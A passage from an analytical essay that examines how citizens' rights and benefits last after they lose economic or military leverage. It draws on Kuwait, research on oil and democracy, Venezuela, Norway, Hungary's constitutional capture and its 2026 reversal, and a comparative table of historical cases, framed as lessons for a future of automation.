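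If the assembly depended on the ruler's need for loyalty against Iraq, we can roughly measure how long it lasted after that need weakened. The danger from Iraq shrank when the United States signed a defence agreement with Kuwait in 1991, and again when it overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. The assembly closed in 2024, 33 years after the agreement and 21 years after the overthrow. But the closure has other plausible explanations. Many Kuwaitis were tired of the deadlock and thought that neighbours without strong assemblies were developing faster, and the new emir was less patient with the assembly than his predecessor.

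### Votes lost, benefits kept

Kuwaitis kept their benefits after they lost their assembly in 2024, as they had during earlier closures. They have free health care, free education through university, cheap electricity and fuel, interest-free housing loans, and a good chance of a government job. During the Iraqi occupation, the government in exile used its foreign investments to support Kuwaitis who had fled abroad.

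Kuwait's campaign to withdraw citizenship separates political from economic rights even more clearly. The government says it is removing citizenship from people who obtained it improperly. By May 2025, AFP had counted more than 37,000 people who had lost it since the previous August, about one in 40 citizens, and the withdrawals continued after that. At least 26,000 of them were women, most of whom had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men. Some found out when their bank cards stopped working. After complaints, the government said these wives would keep their social benefits, but they lost any political rights. The government made no such promise to people accused of forging their papers.

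Kuwaiti courts generally cannot review decisions about nationality. This seriously weakens a Kuwaiti's other protections, because nearly all of them depend on citizenship. A government can spend less without cutting a benefit by reducing the number of people entitled to it. Kuwait also has about 100,000 stateless residents, known as bidoon, many of whose families have lived there for generations. Until the mid-1980s the state gave them much the same access as citizens to services such as schooling and health care, but it then withdrew most of that access.

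The United States, by contrast, took cash welfare away from poor mothers who kept the right to vote. The first protection to fail therefore seems to be the one that causes more trouble for the people in power. Kuwait's rulers could easily afford the benefits, but the assembly was questioning their relatives and blocking their laws. American politicians had little to fear from the votes of mothers on welfare, and many voters disliked paying for the benefits.

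Some rulers share oil money with people who have no vote, and others do not. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, under autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle took most of the money.

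Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a left-wing rebellion in the south when he began to expand public services. The rebellion ended in the mid-1970s, but the services have lasted another 50 years. That is encouraging, though the threat of revolt never quite went away. When protests spread across the Arab world in early 2011, Oman promised 50,000 new government jobs, and Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food.

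The benefits may also be less secure without an assembly. Saudi Arabia, which has no elected legislature, introduced a 5 per cent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, when oil prices were low. Kuwait's assembly had resisted a similar tax. It had also refused for years to let the government borrow, partly because members feared the money would be wasted. The emir's cabinet gave itself permission to borrow in March 2025. That should help it pay for benefits for now, but if it later cuts them, Kuwaitis will have no way to vote against the cuts.

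### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross tested the theory using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most democratic. He allowed for its income, its Muslim population, whether it belonged to the OECD and how democratic it had been five years earlier. Countries that exported more oil and other fuels relative to the size of their economies tended to become less democratic. In 1995 Kuwait's fuel exports were worth 46 per cent of its national income. Ross's estimate implies that exports on that scale would lower a country's score by about 1.6 points over five years.

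The result depends on comparing countries with one another. Ross reports in a footnote that oil's effect is no longer statistically significant when the analysis compares each country only with its own past. Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences might explain why only Portugal became a democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo focused on this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data going back as far as 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their resource income rose. They found signs of harm to democracy in only eight of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy had increased along with resource income in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. Their larger analysis of 163 countries found no harm from oil.

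Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. They pointed out that oil countries should be compared with countries without oil, because democracy spread quickly after the mid-1970s and an oil country could become more democratic but still fall behind. They also argued that most of the two centuries in the data were irrelevant. No country produced much oil before 1918, and foreign companies took a large part of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

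The table shows the chance that a country would become a democracy in a given year. A country counts as an oil producer if its oil and gas income was above $100 per person.

| Years | Oil producers | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.74% | 1.67% |
| 1981–2002 | 1.56% | 3.70% |

At these rates, about 56 per cent of dictatorships without oil would become democracies over the 22 years of the later period, compared with 29 per cent of those with oil. The gap is wider for countries with oil income above $500 per person, whose yearly chance of becoming democracies was 0.74 per cent.

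This is good evidence that oil money began to help dictators when they began to receive it. The size of the effect is much less certain. If the change happened in 1980, Andersen and Ross's preferred model implies that an extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over the next five years. If it happened in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried several measures of democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of them. But Ross (2013) reports in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that a review of 246 estimates from 29 studies found a negative and robust effect overall.

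### What oil does to democracies

Most of this research is about whether oil prevents dictatorships from becoming democracies. Citizens of a democracy facing automation need to know whether they would keep the rights they already have. The evidence on that question is more reassuring, but there is less of it.

In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 to estimate the effect of oil and mineral income separately for dictatorships and democracies. Their figures imply that when this income rises by 10 percentage points of national income, a dictatorship's odds of being a democracy the next year fall by about 40 per cent. A democracy's odds of remaining one fall by only 2 or 3 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Wiens and colleagues' explanation is that voters in Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States could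 already monitor and punish their leaders when large oil revenues arrived.

The study is limited because the countries in its most resource-dependent group, including Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, were all dictatorships. Norway belongs to its low-dependence group, with resource income averaging between 3 and 8 per cent of national income. The study therefore shows that democracies can safely receive some income from oil, but it includes no established democracy that lived mainly on oil, the case that would most resemble full automation.

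Other studies of oil-rich democracies disagree, as Ross notes in the later review. Some find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it helps bring down democracies in poor and middle-income countries or in sub-Saharan Africa. Research inside democracies suggests a milder danger. Elections continued in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, but local politicians who received oil money or similar windfalls had an advantage they had not earned from voters and tended to stay in office longer. Windfalls in Brazil also brought more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor.

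*Institutions and the Resource Curse*, a 2006 article by the economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik, provides the best-known evidence that good institutions prevent natural resources from slowing a country's growth. It compared economic growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990, and scored their institutions from 0 to 1 using measures such as the rule of law, corruption and the risk that the government would seize property. Among countries with weak institutions, those that exported more natural resources grew more slowly. This effect disappeared at a score of about 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached.

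This finding is often used to support claims about democracy that the article did not test. The article measured growth, and a dictatorship can protect investors' property well. Its institutional scores also date from the early 1980s, well after the study period began, so in some countries slow growth may have damaged institutions instead of the other way round. The finding does suggest that institutions must be very good, not just better than average, to cancel out the harm.

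### Venezuela and the two effects of oil on a coup

In Latin America, oil seems to have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours. He argues that oil money can pay for the benefits poorer voters want, so the rich have less reason to fear elections.

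Acemoglu and Robinson's condition for a coup shows how this works. In the moderately unequal society described earlier, the tax was 30 per cent and the threshold for deterring a coup was 22.5 per cent. If oil pays for two-thirds of the benefits, the tax can fall to 10 per cent and the threshold falls to 7.5 per cent. But if a successful coup also let the elite take all the oil money, each member, with an ordinary income of 400, would gain 180 on top of the 30 saved in tax, and the threshold would rise to more than 52 per cent. Oil can therefore reduce the tax the rich pay in a democracy while increasing what they could gain by seizing power, which may be why studies of oil-rich democracies reach such different results.

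Venezuela's democracy benefited from oil for decades. After a revolt removed the country's dictator in January 1958, the main parties agreed to respect election results and share the rewards of office. Oil revenue let them raise wages and expand schools while keeping taxes on the rich low, and two parties took turns in power while much of South America was under military rule. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, incomes fell too, and the democracy lost public support. Soldiers killed hundreds of people during riots over price rises in 1989, and two coups failed in 1992. Hugo Chávez, who had led the first, won the presidency in 1998. His government packed the supreme court in 2004 and used revenue from a new oil boom to reward its supporters, which helped it take control of the remaining democratic institutions. Under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, elections no longer offered a real way to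 change the government. The democracy had lasted about 40 years before Chávez's election and took more than a decade afterwards to fail completely.

### Norway

When Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, its constitution was 155 years old, and all men and women had been able to vote since 1913. It also had strong parties, independent courts, a competent civil service and a free press. No ruler could treat the oil as private income, and voters could remove a government that wasted it.

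Norway takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits, mostly through a special tax, and also owns large shares in the industry. It puts its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad, and parliament decides how much to withdraw. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, governments should spend no more than the fund's expected return over time. That return was first estimated at 4 per cent a year, and since 2017 at 3 per cent. The guideline is not part of the constitution, and governments can exceed it in a bad year, as happened during the pandemic in 2020.

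Norway's spending rule mainly keeps any one government from spending the oil money to win the next election, but the state can still become more dependent on the fund. In 2001, 4 per cent of the fund was about 25 billion kroner. The fund has since grown to more than 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion), so 3 per cent is now at least 600 billion. Withdrawals already cover about a quarter of the government's budget.

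Norwegians have started to argue more about who should pay for the public spending that oil revenue doesn't cover. The wealth tax was one of the most disputed issues before the September 2025 election. UCLA Luskin's *2024 Berggruen Governance Report about Norway's Democracy* still counts the country as an exception to the resource curse, with very high democratic accountability. But it finds growing inequality, declining trust in institutions and a recent weakening of the state's fiscal capacity.

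Norway had all of its advantages at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most. It was also already prosperous and fairly equal when it found oil. Its experience is good evidence that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but does little to show which feature another country should copy.

The Norwegian state still depends on its people despite its oil wealth. About four-fifths of Norwegians aged 20 to 64 have jobs, and taxes on their pay and spending provide much of the government's revenue from outside the fund. About half of employees belong to a union. In July 2022 a strike by offshore workers threatened to cut off more than half of Norway's gas exports within days, while Europe was short of gas because of the war in Ukraine. The government sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration on the first day. Its quick response shows that these workers still have leverage, even though the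 law let the government end their strike.

Norway's oil fund could replace only part of what Norwegians earn. Three per cent of the fund is a little over 100,000 kroner (roughly $10,000) per person a year, and the state already spends that money on public services. If Norwegians' wages disappeared, the government would have to raise most of its budget from the owners of the automated systems that had replaced their work.

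## Hungary since 2010 and the record of written constitutions

Norway was a long-established democracy when it found oil, but Hungary had been one for only 20 years when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the April 2010 election. Within three years Fidesz had replaced the constitution and chosen most of the judges on the court that enforced it.

Hungarians still had economic leverage because the state depended on their work and taxes, so this case is narrower than the others. It shows only how fast a determined government can take over constitutional safeguards by legal means.

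### Three years of legal changes

Fidesz and its small ally, the Christian Democrats, won 52.7 per cent of the party-list vote in 2010 and 263 of the 386 seats. That 68 per cent majority could change any part of the constitution, because Hungary's parliament has a single chamber and an amendment needs only two-thirds of its members. A separate rule required four-fifths of members to agree on how to draft a new constitution, but a two-thirds majority could repeal that rule and did so in July 2010.

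The main obstacle to Fidesz was the Constitutional Court, which could strike down laws. Anyone could ask it to review a law, even someone the law did not affect (Halmai, 2018). Until the summer of 2010, most of the parties in parliament had to agree on a candidate before members could elect a new judge. Fidesz then gave the parties places on the nominating committee in proportion to their seats in parliament, so that Fidesz could choose judges alone.

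That October the court struck down a 98 per cent tax on large severance payments to public employees, because it applied to money people had already received. Three weeks later parliament took away most of the court's power over budget and tax laws. The judges could still overturn such a law for violating human dignity or religious freedom, but not for taking people's property. This restriction on the court was to last as long as public debt exceeded half of national income, and debt never fell that low while Orbán governed.

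In 2011 parliament enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve. By the spring of 2013, Fidesz alone had chosen most of the sitting judges.

Parliament passed the new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, on 18 April 2011, about five weeks after Fidesz introduced the draft. Only the governing parties voted for it, and there was no referendum. When it took effect on 1 January 2012, citizens lost the right to challenge laws that did not affect them. A quarter of the members of parliament could still bring such a challenge together, but the left could reach that number only with the far right's help.

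On the same day, the retirement age for ordinary judges fell from 70 to 62, forcing out about a tenth of them. The head of a new national office, the wife of a prominent Fidesz politician, had wide power over who replaced them.

The Constitutional Court still ruled against the government at times. In 2012 it annulled the new retirement age and parts of the rules that accompanied the constitution. In March 2013, 35 months after its election victory, Fidesz responded with the Fourth Amendment, which wrote several of the annulled rules into the constitution. The amendment also ended the legal force of the court's rulings from before 2012 and barred the judges from reviewing the content of any later amendment.

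In *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary*, Halmai (2018) calls the changes a "constitutional counter-revolution" but points out that they did not bring back a one-party or police state. In *The Illiberal Abuse of Constitutional Courts in Europe*, Castillo Ortiz writes that governments in Poland and Turkey also set out to control their constitutional judges and limit what those judges could review.

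### Rulings that came too late

Hungary belongs to the European Union (EU) and has signed the European Convention on Human Rights, so people who lost their posts could turn to courts outside the country. The US Supreme Court had refused to intervene in *Giles v. Harris*, but the European courts ruled against the Hungarian government. By the time they ruled, other people held those posts.

| Who lost office | When | European ruling | What followed |
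|---|---|---|---|
| Judges aged 62 or over | From mid-2012 | EU Court of Justice, November 2012 | Most took compensation and did not return |
| András Baka, president of the Supreme Court | January 2012 | European Court of Human Rights, May 2014 and, on appeal, June 2016 | Damages, but no return to office |
| András Jóri, data protection commissioner | January 2012 | EU Court of Justice, April 2014 | Compensation, but no return to office |

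The EU court ruled on the retired judges quickly by the standards of international courts, but the judges who were already 62 had to leave by 30 June 2012, more than four months before the ruling. Even Hungary's own Constitutional Court did not annul the rule until 16 July. The EU court treated the matter as age discrimination because EU law had a clear rule against that and nothing as clear on judicial independence. Parliament could comply by compensating those affected and raising the retirement age again in stages, while the new court presidents kept their posts.

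Baka had criticised the government's court reforms. Parliament ended his term as Supreme Court president three and a half years early by replacing the court with a new one, the Kúria, whose president needed five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. Baka's 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count toward this requirement.

Financial pressure on Hungary worked better than rulings. In December 2022 the EU began withholding funds on a large scale. Within six months Orbán's government passed a law giving an elected council of judges more power over appointments, and by the end of 2023 Hungary had regained access to about €10 billion. But EU governments took 12 years to use this pressure, and it did not reverse the capture of the Constitutional Court.

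### How Orbán lost in 2026

Fidesz kept holding elections but changed the electoral rules. A 2011 law cut parliament to 199 seats, ended the second round of voting and gave extra list votes to parties that won districts by a wide margin. In 2014 Fidesz won about 45 per cent of the list vote and again got two-thirds of the seats. It won similar majorities in 2018 and 2022.

On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost to Tisza, a party that was almost unknown until Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, took it over in 2024, and Orbán conceded quickly. Tisza won 53.18 per cent of the vote and Fidesz and its ally 38.61 per cent, according to CGTN's *NEO confirms landslide Tisza Party victory in Hungary election* (2026). Turnout was 79.6 per cent, the highest since the end of communism, and Tisza took 141 seats to Fidesz's 52, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority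 for Tisza* (2026).

Voters used the simplest kind of leverage by withdrawing their votes from a government that still needed them. According to Review of Democracy's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026), Fidesz relied on competitive elections to claim popular support and stopped short of open repression. Several safeguards had therefore survived: opposition parties could organise and campaign, people could protest, and the authorities counted the votes and published the result. Scheppele (2026) writes in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* that Orbán's allies had taken over 80 per cent of media outlets, but the rest and the internet let the opposition reach voters.

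The economy had stagnated for years, and the missing EU money made it harder for Fidesz to buy support before the vote. Kapelner (2026) adds in *Was Hungary a Democracy All Along?* that beating Fidesz still took an exceptionally charismatic challenger and a record number of voters.

Nobody outside Orbán's circle knows whether he considered rejecting the result. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, he had strong economic reasons to accept it. Hungary depends on exports to the rest of the EU, many of them from foreign-owned factories. A government that ignored the election would have risked sanctions, strikes and the loss of the remaining EU funds, so the vote also had economic pressure behind it.

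### Undoing capture with the same majority

Orbán had given allies terms that would outlast several elections. Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz, was due to head the Constitutional Court until 2037, and only five of the court's 15 judges were due to leave before 2030. Scheppele also notes that the president could dissolve parliament if it had not adopted a budget by 31 March, and that any budget needed the consent of a three-member Fiscal Council. Fidesz had appointed all three members, with terms ending in 2029, 2031 and 2034. Two of them could have blocked a budget and given the president grounds to call a new election.

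Scheppele, writing before July, expected President Tamás Sulyok and the court to block the most important reforms, but they did not. In June Sulyok signed an amendment barring anyone who has been prime minister for eight years, including Orbán, from holding the office again. On 13 July parliament passed the 17th Amendment, which removed Sulyok from office. He said he had no choice but to approve it, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026).

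The amendment restored the court's power over tax and budget laws and brought back a retirement age of 70 for its members, which ended the terms of Polt and three others. *A second round in the power fight between Tisza and Fidesz* (Racz, 2026) reports that it also cancelled the Fiscal Council's veto. Fidesz's 2013 rule helped Tisza because it left the judges no clear power to reject an amendment for its content.

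Tisza removed the people best placed to obstruct its new government within three months, but it could do this only because it had two-thirds of the seats. A proportional system would have given it about 110 seats, and it needed 133. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that Fidesz had won almost the same share of seats with almost the same share of the vote in 2022. In Poland, where the Law and Justice party had captured the highest court, a coalition under Donald Tusk won the 2023 election but lacked the votes to override the president or amend the constitution. Three years later, Scheppele writes, it had made only modest progress.

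Replacing captured officials is also different from making their offices independent. Three lawyers from the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, accept in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026) that there was a case for removing Sulyok, but they criticise the government for giving the public only five days to comment and for explaining the removal with little more than a reference to the voters' mandate. The amendment also bans anyone who has sat in parliament for 12 years from standing again, which mainly affects the opposition because most of Tisza's members are new.

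Eleven of the 15 constitutional judges could stay. Fazekas and colleagues proposed ending the terms of all the judges whom Fidesz had chosen alone and giving today's opposition a real say in choosing their successors. Without a rule that gives the opposition such a say, Tisza can fill the court much as Fidesz did. The government has promised a new constitution after broad consultation and a referendum. Whether it gives up the power to write that constitution alone will be better evidence of restoration than the speed of the removals.

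### How long constitutions last

Hungary's earlier constitution dated from 1949, under communist rule, and lasted 62 years as a legal document. Reformers rewrote nearly all of it in 1989, and that democratic version lasted 22 years.

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and found that half lasted no more than about 19 years. Only about a fifth lasted 50 years. The American constitution has been in force since 1789, which makes it a very unusual case from which to judge how long constitutions protect people.

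Constitutions often end when a war, coup or revolution brings in new rulers, but Elkins and colleagues find that their design also affects how long they last. Constitutions last longer if many groups helped to write them, because more people then have a reason to defend them. They also last longer if they are fairly easy to amend, since politicians can adjust them instead of replacing them. Detailed constitutions outlive brief ones, perhaps because bargaining over the details commits each side to the result.

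Orbán's constitution did badly on the first of these features. If Tisza replaces it in 2027 or 2028, it will have lasted about 16 years. The second feature, ease of amendment, can weaken citizens' protection. Hungary's constitution was easy to amend, which allowed Fidesz to take control of the courts without violating it. When a constitution is hard to change, officials may leave its wording intact and ignore it, as southern states ignored the Fifteenth Amendment. A constitution's age is therefore a poor measure of the lag, because the document can long outlast the protection it provided, and a new constitution can keep most of the rights in the old one.

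### Rights with an organisation behind them

In a 2016 article, *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, the law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg examined whether governments in 186 countries respected six political rights more once those rights were in the constitution. Governments did not treat people better after free speech, free movement or a ban on torture was added. The study did find improvement for rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to form a union or a political party, or to practise a religion together.

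Chilton and Versteeg's explanation is that a single person whom the police mistreat can rarely do much about it, and other people have little reason to risk helping. A union, party or church already has members, money and leaders, and it may not survive if it loses the right that protects it. It can sue, call its members onto the streets or bargain with the government. *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) develops the argument and concludes that such organisations can make repression slower and harder but may not stop a sufficiently determined government.

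Causation may run the other way. Strong unions may be why some countries write union rights into their constitutions, and those unions might have protected themselves without those rights. Chilton and Versteeg use several statistical methods to address this, but no method can fully separate the effect of a right from the effect of the strength of the group that demanded it.

Hungary fits the theory only in part. The right to form a party survived, and a party defeated Orbán. But in 2011 parliament withdrew official recognition from most of the country's 300 or so religious groups, leaving a few dozen. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the change in 2014, and the government took more than four years to amend the law. A law of December 2010 had already made strikes in public services much harder. The small churches and the unions had the kind of right that should last under the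 theory, but they had too few members or allies to deter the government from violating it.

### How often declining democracies recover

Orbán's defeat in Hungary looks like either a rare exception or a fairly typical recovery, depending on the statistics used. Most of these statistics come from researchers who use the same source, V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that scores countries' elections and political freedoms from 0 to 1.

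In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) counted 96 declines between 1900 and 2019 that lowered a democracy's score on their democracy measure by at least 0.10 in total. In an average year, only about one stable democracy in 45 entered such a decline. Of the 84 declines that had ended by 2019, only 19 (23 per cent) stopped before democracy broke down.

Since 1993 the yearly risk has been higher, at about one in 37. If that rate and the 23 per cent applied equally to every democracy, half would break down within about 35 years. The actual risk varies, because declines are less likely to start in richer countries. But Boese and colleagues found that wealth made no clear difference to whether a democracy survived a decline once it had begun. Strong courts helped at both stages, although the courts were among the first institutions Hungary's government took over.

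Two later papers are more hopeful. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that 48 per cent of declines since 1900 turned into recoveries, and 70 per cent in the last 30 years. *U-turns*, a short V-Dem paper from January 2025, covers only declines that started in democracies and finds that 46 per cent ended in a recovery after democracy had broken down. But recent recoveries have rarely lasted. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) found that most recoveries before 1994 held for at least five years. Since then only two have, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

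| | Cases counted | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | Declines in democracies, 1900–2019 | Democracy never breaks down | 23% |
| Nord and colleagues | Declines in any country, 1900–2022 | The decline reverses within about five years of ending | 48% |
| V-Dem | Declines in democracies, 1900–2023 | Democracy breaks down, then returns | 46% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Democracies that recovered after 1994 | The recovered level lasts five years | About 10% |

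These findings are mostly compatible. Boese and colleagues stop counting when democracy breaks down, so a country that loses its democracy and regains it three years later is a failure in their figures but a success in those of Nord and colleagues. Of the 44 recoveries that Nord and colleagues found in countries that started as democracies, 39 came after a breakdown. More than half of all the recoveries they found began in countries that were not democracies, and a dictatorship that becomes harsher and then relaxes can count as a recovery.

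The threshold of 0.10 also makes declines look more likely to end a democracy than they are. If voters or judges stop a leader after a fall of 0.05, the case is not in the data. A recovered democracy also fails Bianchi and colleagues' test if it declines again within five years, even if it does not become a dictatorship.

The meaning of "breakdown" matters just as much. V-Dem classed Hungary as an autocracy from the late 2010s because its elections were no longer fair enough. *Why Democracies Survive* found that most democracies outlast leaders who weaken the checks on their power. Its test is whether parties still compete for power, and by that test Hungary's democracy never ended. Kapelner argues that Orbán's defeat cannot settle whether Hungary was still a democracy, since autocrats sometimes lose elections too. For people living under such a government, the label matters less than how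 long the government lasts. When Orbán lost, judges chosen by Fidesz alone had held a majority on the Constitutional Court for about 13 years.

Successful reversals of democratic decline came on average about five years after the decline began, and V-Dem's paper found no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, that had regained its earlier level after more than ten years of decline. Hungary could become the clearest exception. By Bianchi and colleagues' standard, Hungary cannot count as a lasting recovery before 2031, a year after Magyar is due to face another election.

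## What the cases share and where they differ

Hungary is evidence of how fast a government can take over a country's safeguards, but not of how long safeguards last after people lose their leverage, because Hungarians kept theirs. Fidesz passed the amendment that overrode the Constitutional Court 35 months after its election victory. Tisza began undoing this even faster, though *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls its removal of the president and the head of the court both necessary and perilous. Norway provides no evidence of how long safeguards outlast leverage either, since Norwegians have lost neither their leverage nor their rights.

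We can compare nine protections from the other cases. In the last column, the lower figure counts from the latest reasonable date for the loss of leverage and the higher figure from the earliest.

| Group and protection | Leverage or backing lost | First serious breach | End in practice | How it ended | Restoration | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highland tenants: customary claim to land | Military service, 1746–1802 | 1780s | 1807 in Sutherland | Eviction, which the law had always allowed | 1886, for remaining crofts | 5–61 |
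| English cloth workers: limits on machines, hiring and pay | Scarce hand skills, from 1809 | 1790s | 1803–14 | Suspension, then repeal | None | None |
| American coal miners: pensions and health care | Power to strike, 1960–90 | 1960 | Still in force | Partial cuts and drift | 1974–2019, by contract and Congress | 36–66 so far |
| Black southerners: the vote | Federal enforcement, 1877–94 | 1870s | About 1898 in Louisiana | Non-enforcement and new state laws | 1965 | 4–21 |
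| Citizens after mass armies: the vote | Military service, 1945–2011 | None | Still in force | – | – | 15–81 so far |
| Citizens after mass armies: high US taxes on the rich | Military service, 1945–73 | 1964 | 1982 | Repeal | Slight | 9–37 |
| Poor American parents: cash welfare | Strong unions, 1955–83 | 1970s | 1996 | Drift, then repeal | Six months in 2021 | 13–41 |
| American pensioners: Social Security | Strong unions, 1955–83 | 1983 | Still in force | Partial, delayed cuts | – | 43–71 so far |
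| Kuwaitis: elected assembly | Loyalty against Iraq, 1991–2003 | 1976 | 2024 | Suspension by the emir | 1981 and 1992, none since 2024 | 21–33 |

### Choosing the dates

For the Highlands, the early date is the battle of Culloden and the late date is the Sutherland estate's ban on promising land to recruits. Devine (1987) sees the aftermath of Culloden as the last phase of a process that began in the early seventeenth century, and counting from then would add more than a century to the lag. The cloth workers have no lag, because Parliament suspended their laws six years before shearing frames began to spread in Yorkshire.

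The miners' early date reflects the collapse in their numbers. According to the magazine Southern Exposure, their union had 400,000 members in 1945, 200,000 in 1955 and 90,000 by the early 1960s. Their late date marks the end of the Pittston strike. For Black southerners, the early date marks the withdrawal of troops and the late date marks the repeal of the enforcement laws.

The mass army case runs from the end of the Second World War to the end of the draft, in 1973 in the United States and 2011 in Germany. The Kuwait case runs from the country's defence agreement with the United States to the fall of Saddam Hussein. The emir had already closed the assembly twice before the agreement, so leverage had not protected it.

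The dates for unions are the weakest. Membership declined gradually, and cash welfare went mainly to single mothers. Many of them had no job and no union, so when unions declined, they lost an ally more than any leverage of their own.

The median in the last column is 41 years using the early dates and 13 using the late ones. Both figures come from cash welfare, the row with the least reliable dates. The choice of date therefore matters about as much as any difference between the cases.

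### Six explanations

Social Security is the best evidence that keeping the vote protects people. Republicans were afraid to change it in 2005 even though they controlled both houses of Congress. But mothers on cash welfare could vote too, and Congress abolished their programme. Pensioners were far more numerous and more likely to vote, so politicians had more to fear from them.

Organisation helped the miners. Their union lobbied for more than four years to get the 2019 rescue, according to UMWA's *Pensions & Retiree Health Care*. The unemployed miners of 1960 had little say in the union, and 35,000 of them lost their health cards in a single day, as Southern Exposure reports. The cloth trade shows a similar contrast. British History Online suggests that spinning machines spread quietly in Wiltshire because they mainly replaced women scattered across the countryside. But when an employer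 in Trowbridge tried to introduce the fly-shuttle, which sped up weaving, the weavers rioted. Eleven years later, most weavers in the county had still not seen one.

Yet the same trade is the best counterexample, because its organised workers could delay machines but could not save their laws. The miners' union could not always protect what it had won either. In 1977 and 1978, although the union could still strike for 110 days, the coal companies ended the fund's medical programme and moved working miners to private insurance (Mulcahy 1988, *Serving the union*).

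Written law worked best in Illinois, where the constitution stopped the state from cutting its employees' pensions. The Fifteenth Amendment is the clearest case against relying on written law, because it affected the methods of the delegates at Louisiana's 1898 convention much more than their results. A leading delegate said the aim was white supremacy "to the extent to which it could be legally and Constitutionally done", according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day*.

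A law's wording can also become outdated. *The Industrial Revolution* explains that by 1806 it was unclear whether the gig mills in Wiltshire were the same machines that Parliament had banned in 1552. Once the parliamentary committee was satisfied that the mills did good work, it had no interest in enforcing the ban.

The vote outlasted high taxes on the rich after mass armies ended, as we would expect if protections last because they are cheap for the powerful. But American welfare programmes are strong evidence against this explanation. Congress abolished cash welfare and kept Social Security, even though the grant that replaced cash welfare was worth only about 1 per cent of federal spending in 1996, while Social Security took more than a fifth.

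Outside enforcement best explains why Black southerners lost the vote after the federal government stopped protecting it and regained it when protection returned. Hungary counts against this explanation, because European courts ruled for officials Orbán's government had removed, but most of those officials got compensation instead of their jobs back.

Automatic increases protected Social Security from the inflation that eroded cash welfare. The miners' fund also received an automatic payment on every ton of coal, but the rate stayed the same for 19 years. Southern Exposure quotes the union leader John L. Lewis as saying that the companies could end the fund by refusing to renew it when a contract expired.

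An automatic payment becomes less secure when the activity that funds it shrinks. Later contributions to the miners' pensions depended largely on hours worked, which fell from about 160 million in 1984 to 4.6 million in the year to June 2018, according to the *Written Testimony of Lorraine Lewis* (2019), by the director of the miners' funds. By then there were 28 pensioners for every working miner.

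None of these explanations fits every case. The vote and outside enforcement fit best, because they help explain when protections came back as well as when they failed. Crofters gained security two years after Parliament gave many of them the vote. Black southerners regained their rights after millions of Black Americans had moved to states where politicians competed for their support.

In Kuwait, former assembly members and civic groups campaigned during both earlier closures, according to the Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*. The ruling family agreed to elections only when dangers abroad meant it needed popular support. These restorations fit Leicht's thick-veneer view, since each group had gained new leverage or a powerful ally. The crofters' law is a partial exception, because Devine credits it partly to growing public sympathy. Even with allies,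 the crofters waited 79 years and Black voters in Louisiana waited 67.

### Rights and money, open repeal and quiet decline

The cases differ in whether political rights or material benefits lasted longer. After mass armies ended, citizens kept the vote while taxes on the rich fell. Poor American mothers also kept the vote but lost their cash benefit. Kuwaitis, by contrast, kept their benefits after losing their assembly.

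A more consistent difference is that political rights were lost faster than benefits. Black voter registration in Louisiana fell by 96 per cent in four years, and Kuwait's emir closed the assembly in one evening, while cash welfare took 26 years to lose almost half its value. Governments can reduce a payment gradually, but they usually gain most from excluding voters before those voters can respond at an election. Losing a political right can also put benefits at risk, as it did when Black southerners lost the vote and their children's schools lost teachers. Kuwaitis have kept their benefits for two and a half years without an assembly, but that is too short a time to show that the benefits are safe.

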